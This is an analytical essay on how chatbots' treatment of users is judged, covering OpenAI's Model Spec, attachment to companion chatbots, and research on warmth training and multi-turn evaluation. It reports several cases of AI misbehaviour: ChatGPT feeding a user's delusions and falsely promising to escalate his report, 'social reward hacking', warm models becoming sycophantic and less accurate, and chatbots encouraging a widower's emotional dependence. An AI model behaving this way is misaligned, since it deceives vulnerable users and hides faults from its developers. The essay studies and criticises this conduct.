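Suppose a man who has moved to a new city talks to an assistant every evening and asks it to stop suggesting that he meet people. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's written rules, he would get nearly the same treatment. Anthropic lets users switch off suggestions of professional help when there is no sign of risk, so Claude could reasonably grant this similar request, but it would have to judge whether he would endorse the habit on reflection. OpenAI added its section on real-world ties as a root rule, so he could not cancel it. GPT could stop repeating the suggestion but should still not encourage him to withdraw from other people.

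He may be treated differently in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach them its values. OpenAI had earlier explained that such gaps can arise because training lags behind a revision or accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, or because a model gives the right answers in training for reasons that lead to mistakes elsewhere.

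### The changes of October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to recognise signs of mental and emotional distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services where appropriate. Until then OpenAI had been passing the most sensitive parts of conversations to slower reasoning models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

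OpenAI made these measurements itself. According to an accompanying blog post, it wrote guides to good and bad responses on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, then used recent ChatGPT conversations to estimate the reductions. Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 responses from different models and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable responses rose from 50% to 97%.

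The responses probably did improve, because the clinicians and the automated tests agree on the direction of the change. But the 80% reduction is relative. If 50 in every 1,000 responses to people in distress fell short before the update, 10 would still fall short after it. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what OpenAI counts as a good response is partly a matter of opinion. None of these figures measures whether users felt better afterwards or saw more of their friends.

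OpenAI has kept making corrections. On 27 October 2025 it extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added the section on real-world ties. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. An update in March 2026 reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which can keep a conversation going after the user has what they came for. In its log, OpenAI describes that change as an improvement in tone and gives no measurement of its effect.

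### Users bear the cost of discovery

The people who discover a fault after release are often the people it harms. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks. For nearly a month around May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation within OpenAI.

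This is particularly damaging for iterative deployment, which depends on developers finding out about faults. ChatGPT gave Brooks a false assurance when he was trying to report it. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the evidence was not hard to detect. The update on distress came about five months after the episode. Brooks had no protection comparable to that of a drug trial, in which participants consent to the risk, doctors monitor them, and the organisers can stop the trial if too many come to harm.

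Developers can reply that waiting also harms people. Someone who would have used an assistant to understand a diagnosis or leave a violent partner gets no help from a product still in testing. Further tests also might not have revealed the fault. Jang also promised more tests of emotional impact and said the results would be used in the Spec. The developers' reply justifies releasing a model that may have unknown faults, but it does not excuse responding slowly to faults that existing tools can detect. A developer could answer much of the objection by releasing a model to a few people first, giving them a reliable way to report harm, and deciding in advance how much harm would lead it to withdraw the model.

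### Developers judge their own corrections

OpenAI wrote the Spec, trains models to follow it and reports how well they do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the company's general test, which has 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. An OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

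GPT-5 Thinking therefore gave itself the highest mark. It may deserve that mark, and its lead of two percentage points over the newer model could easily be chance in a test of this size. But language models sometimes favour answers that resemble their own, so a grader from another company would be more convincing. As a precaution, researchers reviewed every conversation and scoring guide, and checked the guides against responses that people had labelled. Guo and Wolfe also warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. The test uses simple, everyday conversations, so it would probably miss a delusion that grew over several weeks.

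The developers' best answer is that they publish their principles. An outsider who thinks a response is wrong can then point to the rule it breaks and tell whether the company made a mistake or intended the behaviour, which is harder when a company keeps its rules secret. Outsiders still cannot repeat the October 2025 measurements, because they cannot see the conversations that OpenAI used.

Outside testers can still examine the finished product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. By early October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media had tested it extensively, found failures in five key areas and judged it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group and the company may simply have different standards for teenagers, but a parent who had seen only OpenAI's announcements would not have known about the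 dispute.

### Whose morals the restrictions express

A general-purpose assistant serves people who disagree about right and wrong, and its makers have to decide what it will refuse. Wester, Lee and van Berkel (2023), in *Moral Transparency as a Mitigator of Moral Bias in Conversational User Interfaces*, define moral bias as a predetermined understanding of what is right or wrong. They argue that designers pass their own moral bias on to chatbots, intentionally or not, and that it will sometimes conflict with the user's. In March 2023 they asked ChatGPT why Eindhoven is better than Amsterdam. It replied that, as an AI language model, it could not call either place objectively better. A user who wanted a playful argument would not learn from this reply who had decided against giving one, or why.

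Wester and colleagues propose "moral transparency", which means making the moral view behind a refusal clear to the user. They compare a good refusal to a guide dog disobeying an unsafe command. They would also let users choose among response styles, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did at the time. They did not test either proposal on users. One of their suggested replies, to a user who calls climate change a sham, accuses him of knowing better and asks whether he cares about the next generation. This makes the designer's outlook clear but also presses it on the user. The chatbot could correct his factual mistake without questioning his character.

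Developers reply that they set few firm rules and let users change the rest. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get the plan without a lecture on ethics. OpenAI argues that training models to obey only the instructions OpenAI considers good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company committed to customisation and to users' freedom to explore ideas without arbitrary restrictions. It also invites the public to object to its principles, and has revised them in response.

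This answers the complaint about lectures well, but the complaint about power less well. OpenAI still decides which rules users may change. One of its goals for the Spec is to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm, so some restrictions may serve the company more than the user. Users can avoid the council's exclusions by opening another assistant, but they have few alternatives if the handful of companies that make the leading assistants all refuse the same request.

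Other critics think OpenAI restricts adults too little. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, points out that the company bars the teen version of ChatGPT from suggesting it has personal feelings for the user. He concludes that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and leaves the adult version as it is for profit. OpenAI, which emphasizes autonomy, could reply that adults may take risks that a company should not offer to children. This is persuasive for violent fiction, because adults who ask for it know what they are getting. It is less persuasive for hints of affection, because people who come to believe that a chatbot loves them have not knowingly chosen to be misled.

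## The view that the relationship between user and machine is what should be judged

A user's belief that a chatbot loves them usually grows over weeks, out of hundreds of messages that might each pass a safety test. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to judge the pattern that forms between a person and a chatbot over time.

Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening. In the first month, he mentions that his sister has invited him to lunch, and the chatbot replies that lunch sounds lovely. By the sixth month, he has turned his sister down three times. He tells the chatbot that he prefers its company, and it replies that it enjoys their evenings too. Neither reply would stand out in a list of test results, and both would be fairly harmless if he still saw his sister every Sunday. An evaluator can find the problem only by considering the replies alongside what has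 happened to him.

### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) named this view and developed a theory of it in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. Developers usually assume that people's wants are stable and exist before they use the system, and therefore that users' feedback shows how well it is doing. Kirk and colleagues object that a long relationship with a chatbot changes both what users want and how they judge its answers. Socioaffective alignment is the attempt to align a system with human goals while allowing for this influence.

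Suppose that in January a woman rates frank advice 7 out of 10 and reassurance 6. Her chatbot mostly reassures her, because training on other people's ratings led it to. By June she has grown used to this, and rates reassurance 8 and frank advice 5. A developer who looked at the June ratings would correctly conclude that she prefers reassurance, but the chatbot helped create that preference.

Kirk and colleagues call the resulting danger "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system earns its reward in a way its makers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. A chatbot does something similar if it uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that lengthen conversations or improve ratings but harm the user's wellbeing. This can happen even if neither the company nor the user intends it.

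They also explain why some exchanges feel like relationships. In human relationships, each person's behaviour affects the other, neither person can be replaced without changing the relationship, and past meetings influence later ones. Chatbots that remember and adapt to a user imitate all of this. They think the user's perception of a relationship is what matters, and that whether the machine feels anything is largely irrelevant.

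Such a relationship can set a person's interests against each other in several ways:

- **Present comfort and long-term growth.** A chatbot that writes every awkward email meets today's request, but may leave the user less able to write one. Designers could add some deliberate difficulty, at the price of annoying people.
- **Influence and autonomy.** People take advice more readily from those they feel close to. A trusted chatbot could help a user make a decision or could gradually start making decisions for them, and it is hard to tell when one has become the other.
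- **Machine and human ties.** A companion may relieve loneliness, but a partner who never disagrees may leave the user less practised at compromise. Lonely people also tend to become more attached, which could draw them further from other people.

Kirk and colleagues pose these conflicts as questions and don't say how much weight to give present comfort. An evaluator who adopts their framework still needs a theory of wellbeing to judge the widower's case.

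### Kempt's proposal of a new social status

Hendrik Kempt took a relational approach before he helped develop the idea of appropriateness for chatbots. In *Chatbots and the Domestication of AI* (2020), he argues that chatbots bring uncertainty into social life, and that people could reduce it by giving chatbots a new status of their own. People could then benefit from chatbots without the losses that come from confusing them with humans. He calls this process a second domestication.

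Dogs illustrate how such a status might work. Nobody has to decide whether a dog is a person or a tool, because dogs have their own place in households and people broadly know what to expect of them. If chatbots had a settled status, the widower might know that he can enjoy the conversation, that the chatbot will not grieve if he leaves, and that a company is responsible for what the chatbot tells him.

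The comparison with dogs fails in one important respect, because a company can change a chatbot's character overnight, which no breeder can do to a dog. Replika's maker altered its chatbots considerably in 2023, and *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots* uses Reddit posts to study how users tried to adapt. According to *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), people in romantic relationships with their Replikas suffered a sudden rupture, and a sanction meant to protect children hurt these users. A shared understanding of what chatbots are would give users little security unless it also limited what companies may do to the chatbots.

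### How attachment forms

Attachment starts with human-like cues, such as a name, a joke, or the word "I". *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Stefanie Klein, who found that, on average, such cues slightly increase trust, rapport and other social responses to text chatbots. The effect varies with the cue and the task, and in some settings cues unsettle people or make them angrier. Even if the average effect is small, the effect on a few lonely users could be large.

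Cues encourage people to attribute a mind to the chatbot. The psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues traced this tendency to people's familiarity with human minds and their wish for company and to predict what things will do. It also matters that the chatbot seems to be the source of its messages. Kirk and colleagues point out that British people spend almost five hours a day on their phones without befriending them, because a phone only passes on what others say. Users can also become attached to a chatbot without attributing a full mind to it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 heavy chatbot users and interviews with 30, uses the term "bounded personhood" to describe how people form deep attachments to a chatbot while denying that it has "real" human qualities.

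People are likely to disclose more when they sense a sympathetic mind. Friends usually confide in each other, so each has something to lose. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, stress that a chatbot responds to confidences without being vulnerable or accountable. Meanwhile, the company behind it may acquire an intimate record of the user.

The exchange can nevertheless feel mutual. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, attributes this partly to "relational continuity", the user's sense that past conversations remain available within an ongoing relationship. If the widower once described his wife's garden and the chatbot now asks about the roses, he may feel that it has been thinking of her, though the software may only have retrieved a stored note.

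User and chatbot influence each other. Preference training rewards replies that seem warm, so the chatbot tends to validate what the user believes. The user returns with a stronger version of the belief, and the chatbot validates that too. Maurich Novelli and colleagues think this loop can affect even people who use a chatbot mainly for practical tasks. They draw on research from several fields, but each step could be real without the whole loop being common.

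### Which claims have evidence

Ferrario and colleagues searched eight databases and repositories in October 2025 for work on the ethics of human-like chatbots built on language models. They found 910 records and kept 22 studies, of which only six were empirical. The table shows how many studies they cite for each of the main harms, and how many of those were empirical.

| Claimed harm | Studies cited | Empirical studies among them |
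|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on a chatbot's advice | 5 | 0 |
| People expect real empathy or therapy from it | 5 | 2 |
| Stereotyping, harassment or exclusion | 3 | 2 |
| The relationship lacks authenticity and mutuality | 3 | 0 |
| People become dependent or delay seeking help | 2 | 1 |
| People share more private data | 2 | 0 |
| Social connection between people deteriorates | 2 | 0 |
| Users' dignity suffers | 1 | 0 |

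How often researchers make a claim is therefore a poor guide to how well this literature supports it. They warn of overreliance on advice as often as of misplaced expectations of empathy, but none of the studies cited for overreliance is empirical. The counts of empirical studies are also only a rough measure of evidence, because an empirical study may argue that a harm exists without having measured it, and the reviewers did not assess the studies' quality. They also excluded experiments that lacked an explicit ethical argument, so researchers may have investigated a harm even where the count is zero. Experiments alone cannot settle the claims about authenticity and dignity, because these depend partly on what people ought to value.

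### Whether talking to a chatbot offends dignity

In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that people can wrong themselves by treating a chatbot as an equal. They start from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of respect. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move without having to persuade him that the world would be better if fewer people had their feet stepped on. When you make that demand, you presuppose that he can recognise your moral standing, and so you also recognise his.

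Van der Rijt and colleagues conclude that users who treat a chatbot as a fellow moral agent debase themselves, even if unintentionally. Such users recognise the chatbot's authority to make demands on them, but it cannot recognise theirs, so they are submitting to it. The paper compares them to the Roman senators in the legend that Caligula wanted to make his horse a consul and have the senators heed its "advice".

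On this view, some uses are worse than others. Asking a chatbot for the weather in Oslo is like pressing a button on a cash machine. Asking it to fit more work into the week without neglecting one's family presupposes that it can judge what counts as neglect. A customer who complains to a chatbot wants sincere acknowledgement, which it cannot give. Companion chatbots are the worst case because they are designed to simulate mutual care.

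The best objection is that people can speak to something as if it were a person without granting it any authority. The widower may wish his chatbot good night, but he will also close it mid-sentence, and he would probably laugh if it demanded an apology. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that thanking a toaster is harmless make-believe, but reply that companies don't always present companions as make-believe and that even sophisticated users may sometimes fall for the illusion. Their conclusion therefore depends on how often users are fooled, and the finding of bounded personhood suggests that even deeply attached users can keep in mind what they are talking to.

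They also hold that relief from loneliness cannot excuse the offence, because putting one's interests above one's dignity is itself a failure of self-respect. That is harsh on someone who knows that he is talking to a machine and feels better for it. Their argument is more convincing about the customer with a complaint, who may have no human to turn to. But in that case the company shows the disrespect, and one can criticise it without accusing the customer of debasing himself.

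### Whether an absent speaker destabilises users

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, try to explain why some people develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots. They argue that the form of the conversation is part of the cause. A chatbot's language implies that somebody is there who understands and remembers, but nobody is. They call this conflict "ontological dissonance".

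It can arise without any emotion. In one of Brosnahan and Lipińska's examples, a user asks a model to calculate a SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and gets a wrong answer. When the user asks why, the model's first reply attributes the error to another hash in its "cache", and a later one says it was "lazy and overconfident". Brosnahan and Lipińska regard the second explanation as false too, because it describes a deliberating self that does not exist.

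Most people deal with the conflict by treating the chatbot as a tool. A lonely or distressed user may instead get caught in what the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and his colleagues called a double bind, in which someone receives incompatible messages and cannot comfortably leave. Their theory concerned families. In a typical case, a parent asks a child for a hug but stiffens when the child approaches. A user who is attached to a chatbot feels that leaving would mean abandoning someone, but has to ignore the fact that no one is there in order to stay.

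Disclaimers may not help a user who believes that a chatbot has feelings. If the chatbot says it has none, the user may decide that the company forbids it to admit them. The conversation then continues as warmly as before, and the user treats each denial as further evidence that the chatbot is hiding a mind.

This is a plausible account of why correction sometimes fails, but it does not show that the absence of a speaker causes the harm. Every chatbot user encounters that absence, and very few become deluded. Differences between users must therefore explain much of the harm, along with features that vary between models, such as sycophancy. Brosnahan and Lipińska describe their argument as philosophical and accept that most users cope. They cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or hundreds of thousands of people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but acknowledge that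 it does not show whether the distress began before the chatbot use. The estimate also includes no comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots.

Researchers could test part of the theory by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a chatbot. Both would be equally accurate and equally willing to disagree, but only one would refer to itself as "I" and claim to have feelings. If both groups became equally confused about what they were talking to, that would count against the theory.

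### Whether designers owe users a fiduciary's loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of a person who depends on their expertise. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a company takes on similar duties when it designs a chatbot to behave like a human adviser. The company would have to put users' best interests ahead of engagement, disclose conflicts of interest and protect confidences. A chatbot funded by payday lenders, for example, would have to disclose that funding when a user asked about small-business loans.

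Erickson answers the objection that tools cannot owe loyalty by placing the duty on the companies that design and deploy them. He rejects the complaint that this would be impractical, arguing that law firms and medical practices manage it. He also argues that a loyal chatbot would not have to be overbearing, since it could answer a question about vaping and mention the risks, much as a sensible adviser would.

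A harder problem is that professional loyalty works partly because each profession has a limited job. A doctor looks after a patient's health and a lawyer handles a client's case, but a companion chatbot may be involved in every part of a person's life. A company bound to serve the widower's best interests would have to decide whether that means putting his enjoyment, his own wishes or his friendships first. Erickson recognises that ideas of best interest vary between cultures and that telling protection from interference takes careful judgement, but the duty would still give the company a reason to decide what is good for him.

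This objection largely doesn't apply to the duties to disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences, since they don't require a theory of the good life. These duties also seem too important to depend on a chatbot's manner. An impersonal chatbot that secretly favoured a lender would mislead borrowers just as badly as a friendly one.

### What the view asks of designers

Designers who accept this view would have to study the same users for months, stop treating long conversations as a sign of success, and decide what kind of relationship to encourage. Maurich Novelli and colleagues advise treating chatbots primarily as tools that support human systems, rather than as substitutes for human relationships. Brosnahan and Lipińska go further and say chatbots should not simulate capacities they lack. They suggest interruptions and limits on continuity to remind users that they are dealing with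 an artefact.

The Stanford report by Linthicum and others is more accepting of companions. It came out of a November 2025 workshop that Anthropic helped to organise. Researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI attended. The report mainly recommends that companions be places to practise human connection. It assigns safeguards to companies, long-term studies to academics, public education to civil society, and rules on age checks and liability to policymakers. Participants disagreed about erotic role-play, about how much intimacy a companion should foster, and about when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

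Practising a conversation with a chatbot requires some of the simulation that Brosnahan and Lipińska want to remove. Teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used role-play to rehearse difficult conversations before having them offline. A girl who wants to practise telling her mother that she is failing maths needs the chatbot to sound hurt or angry. A designer could allow this within a scene that has a clear beginning and end, then have the chatbot drop the role and ask when she plans to talk to her mother. The design would succeed if users went on to have the real conversation, which the company could check by asking a sample of them a week later.

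Judging relationships also creates a privacy problem. Kirk and colleagues want systems that can flag worrying patterns before they develop, and some of the work that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed recommends automatic detection of over-attachment, followed by human review. To do either, a company would have to analyse its users' most intimate conversations, which conflicts with a fiduciary's duty of confidence. The company could reduce this conflict by studying volunteers, or by showing users their own patterns without passing them to staff.

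### The case for companionship

Some philosophers think a company can legitimately set out to build a companion. Kempt (2022) argues in *Synthetic Friends* that people can be friends with machines in a meaningful sense and that such friendships may contribute to a good life. *Human-AI friendship* (2022) rejects the common requirement that a friend must feel love or something similar. The philosopher John Danaher points out that people cannot inspect each other's minds, so they have to judge friends by how consistently they behave. If a machine behaved in the same way, he thinks it would be arbitrary to hold it to a stricter standard.

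Prvulovich (2025) replies in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* that people have other evidence. We know that we have feelings ourselves, so we can reasonably infer that other humans do, whereas what we know about language models gives us reason to doubt the feelings they display, just as we doubt an actor's tears on stage. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* adds that friendly behaviour is evidence of friendship, not friendship itself. These are good reasons to deny that current chatbots are friends in the ordinary sense.

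They are weaker reasons for thinking that nobody should build companions. Prvulovich considers the suggestion that an AI friend differs in kind from a human friend, as an audiobook differs from a printed book, and answers that the intimacy each offers is not comparable. But a companion can be worth having without being comparable to a friend. People get comfort from novels, pets and familiar voices on the radio, and the Stanford report lists reduced loneliness and support for people with few other options among the possible benefits of companions. The widower may know exactly what the chatbot is and still prefer its conversation to a silent house. An evaluator who objects on his behalf would have to show that the chatbot is displacing something that matters more, such as lunch with his sister.

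## Whether testing a finished chatbot shows what its design does

The widower's companion is warm because its makers trained it to be. If they made it warmer last month, an evaluator might want to know what else changed. People who judge a chatbot by its behaviour alone expect her to find out by testing the finished product, while people who think the design matters expect her to miss things unless she knows what the makers did. An experiment published in *Nature* in April 2026 bears directly on this disagreement, because the researchers changed the tone of five models and then looked for side effects.

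### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, defined warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. They suspected that warmth would reduce accuracy, because people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths and language models learn from what people write.

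The researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to keep every factual detail while adding empathy, reassurance and the manner of a trusted friend. They then fine-tuned five models on the new replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

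Each original model and its warm version answered 500 questions from each of three popular sets, which covered trivia, common misconceptions and medicine. They also answered 125 questions on disinformation such as conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm one began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", and claimed that declassified American documents supported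 the idea. The university and the paper's abstract also report increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than any of the averages above and presumably describe the worst combinations of model and question.

The researchers then added a sentence or two to the same questions, so that the user mentioned a feeling, a relationship with the chatbot or how much depended on the answer. In some versions the user also suggested a wrong answer.

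| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| How much was at stake | 7.42 |
| Any remark about the relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap widened by 60% when users expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. Warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a user's false belief. OpenAI found the same sycophancy in its own update.

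### Other explanations for the errors

Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. They first gave the models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a set of school mathematics problems and a collection of harmful requests. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, and refused about as many of the harmful requests. The one exception was the small Llama, whose general knowledge score fell by 8.6 points.

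The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. When the researchers adjusted for length, the increase in errors fell only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most informative check was to train three of the larger models on the same conversations in a cold style, with direct, concise and unemotional replies. If training on these conversations had itself raised error rates, the cold models should have made more errors too. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below.

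Finally, the researchers used the system prompt to tell the same three models to be warm, without training them. Accuracy fell again, by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b when the user stated a false belief, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent.

### What a tester would have found

An evaluator who used only the knowledge, mathematics and refusal tests would have found almost nothing wrong with four of the five warm models. This result supports people who want to know how a chatbot was designed. Ibrahim and colleagues thought to test the models with sad users because they knew the models had been trained to sound caring and what caring people tend to do.

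But the researchers found all the errors by asking questions and marking the answers, which supports people who judge chatbots by their behaviour. Developers often use the same trivia and medical question sets, and the warm models did worse on them even when users mentioned no feelings, so standard tests did not entirely miss the change. Now that the method is public, anyone can add a sad sentence to a medical question and try it on any chatbot, however little its maker discloses.

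An evaluator who only read the design documents would have done worst of all. She would have found an instruction to preserve every fact and could reasonably have concluded that the new tone was harmless.

An evaluator would also have needed another model to compare the warm one with. The warm GPT-4o still made fewer mistakes than the original small Llama, so anyone who tested it alone might have thought it fairly accurate. They could have measured its error rate correctly without learning that a change of tone had raised it. Error rates may be enough for a hospital choosing between two chatbots, but a company that wants to fix its chatbot needs to know what causes the errors. It can usually test the earlier version too, which outsiders may not have. This doesn't settle whether an evaluator who knows about the design should count it in her verdict.

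### Whether warmth was the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They argue that the experiment lacked a neutral control, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters (adjustable connections), some on the original replies and some on warm ones.

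The models' accuracy on the trivia, misconception and medical questions fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the training material, which is long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions. When they trained models on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even with warm replies.

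This seriously challenges the University of Oxford's statement that warmth itself is the cause, but the two experiments are less contradictory than they look. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold training only on larger ones. The small Llama was also the only model in the Oxford experiment that lost general knowledge. Perhaps any further training harms small models, while larger ones are harmed mainly by training for warmth. The question formats also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for medicine and misconceptions, and a model that picks the right option may still give a misleading answer when it writes to a sad person in its own words.

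Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth in one respect. In their second experiment, they trained some models to be warm about everything and others to match their tone to the subject, for instance by being firm with a user who was wrong. The uniformly warm models scored lower in all three cases, by 7 to 29 points, on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

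The cold control also has a weakness, because cold replies are not neutral. Training a model to be direct and concise might improve its accuracy enough to hide damage from the training itself. Both teams agree that the finished models got worse, but they disagree about which part of the training was responsible. Testing the finished models can't resolve this disagreement, but researchers could largely resolve it by training the larger models on the original replies.

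Other work suggests that developers can avoid some of the drawbacks of training a chatbot to be warm. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training weakened some small models' refusals of harmful requests, but that training on conversations in which a warm assistant calms a difficult user did not.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial companies use more elaborate training than theirs, and that real messages may rarely combine sadness with a factual question. They chose questions with clear answers, which leaves out much of what people ask a companion. All five models date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were accurate, up to about 6% of the rest could have contained mistakes,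 and a reply that softened a correction would have directly taught the models to be inaccurate.

### Testing whole conversations

The warmth experiment scored one answer at a time, but some behaviour appears only later in a conversation. For *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues had an AI model play a user in five-exchange conversations with four chatbots, and looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming feelings or a personal history. For nine of these behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening exchange, so a test of one reply would have missed them. Once a chatbot had behaved in a human-like way, it was also more likely to do so in its next reply.

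To check their measure, these researchers asked 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini, the first instructed to show many of the behaviours and the second to show few. On a five-point scale of how human the chatbot seemed, the first version averaged 4 and the second 3.25. The measure therefore predicts people's impressions, but this result doesn't show whether those impressions harm them.

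A more demanding test concerns users who become attached to the chatbot. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four characters, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree of 58 who begins with small talk. In some conversations the character gradually treated the chatbot as a person, grew fond of it or let it replace other people. In others the character did all three, and in a control condition the character did none of them. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models from four companies. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 (maintaining a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment).

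When the character did all three, six of the eight models, all but Anthropic's two, encouraged the attachment significantly more than in the control condition. In its tenth reply to Ray, one of Google's models wrote, "You aren't just a session of data to me; you are Ray". Asking the same model a single question about loneliness would probably not have produced that sentence.

Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku to 0.99 for an older version of xAI's Grok. Claude had played both the user and the judge, which might have favoured Anthropic, but a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order. The size of the differences is much less certain. The highest average was 7.1 times the lowest with the first judge and 2.4 times with the second, and the two judges' scores led to different conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons.

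Large and small models from the same company behaved alike, so Singh and colleagues infer that the companies' training choices matter more than a model's size. This is plausible, but they didn't see how any company trained its models. Companies differ in their data, written principles and reward signals all at once, so the test cannot show which choice made Grok more encouraging than Claude. The warmth experiment could come closer to identifying a cause because the researchers controlled the training.

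*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), covers far more kinds of conduct. It turns 26 existing and newly submitted tests into 809 criteria for what a chatbot should or should not do. An AI model played teenagers and adults in 48,540 conversations of up to six exchanges with ten recent models, and often tried to make them fail. Another AI model judged the results, and agreed with the majority of human experts in 83% of the cases that both reviewed.

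The chatbots showed good conduct in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided bad conduct in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for that. The models differed much more in avoiding bad conduct, where success rates ranged from 30% to 68%, than in showing good conduct, where they ranged from 59% to 75%. An evaluator who tested only how helpful the chatbots were would have missed most of the difference between the models.

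In one conversation, a user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra whether to take a job in another city. The model first helped the user weigh the options. When the user grew impatient, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, it said it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. Someone who read only the first or last reply would have thought the model left the decision to the user.

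Some of the criteria are debatable. For example, the models avoided inviting further conversation only about once in 60 attempts, but a useful follow-up question might count as a failure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also warn that their conversations are stress tests, so the failure rates do not measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use. They tested the models without the memory, interface and safeguards of the finished products, which could make a chatbot's conduct better or worse.

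### Changes in the user

Simulated conversations also leave out how a chatbot's replies affect a real person. Singh and colleagues told the model playing Ray to keep growing more attached even if the chatbot resisted. A real widower might take a frank reply badly and leave, or he might ring his sister. The test shows which chatbots encouraged Ray, but not whether discouraging him would have helped.

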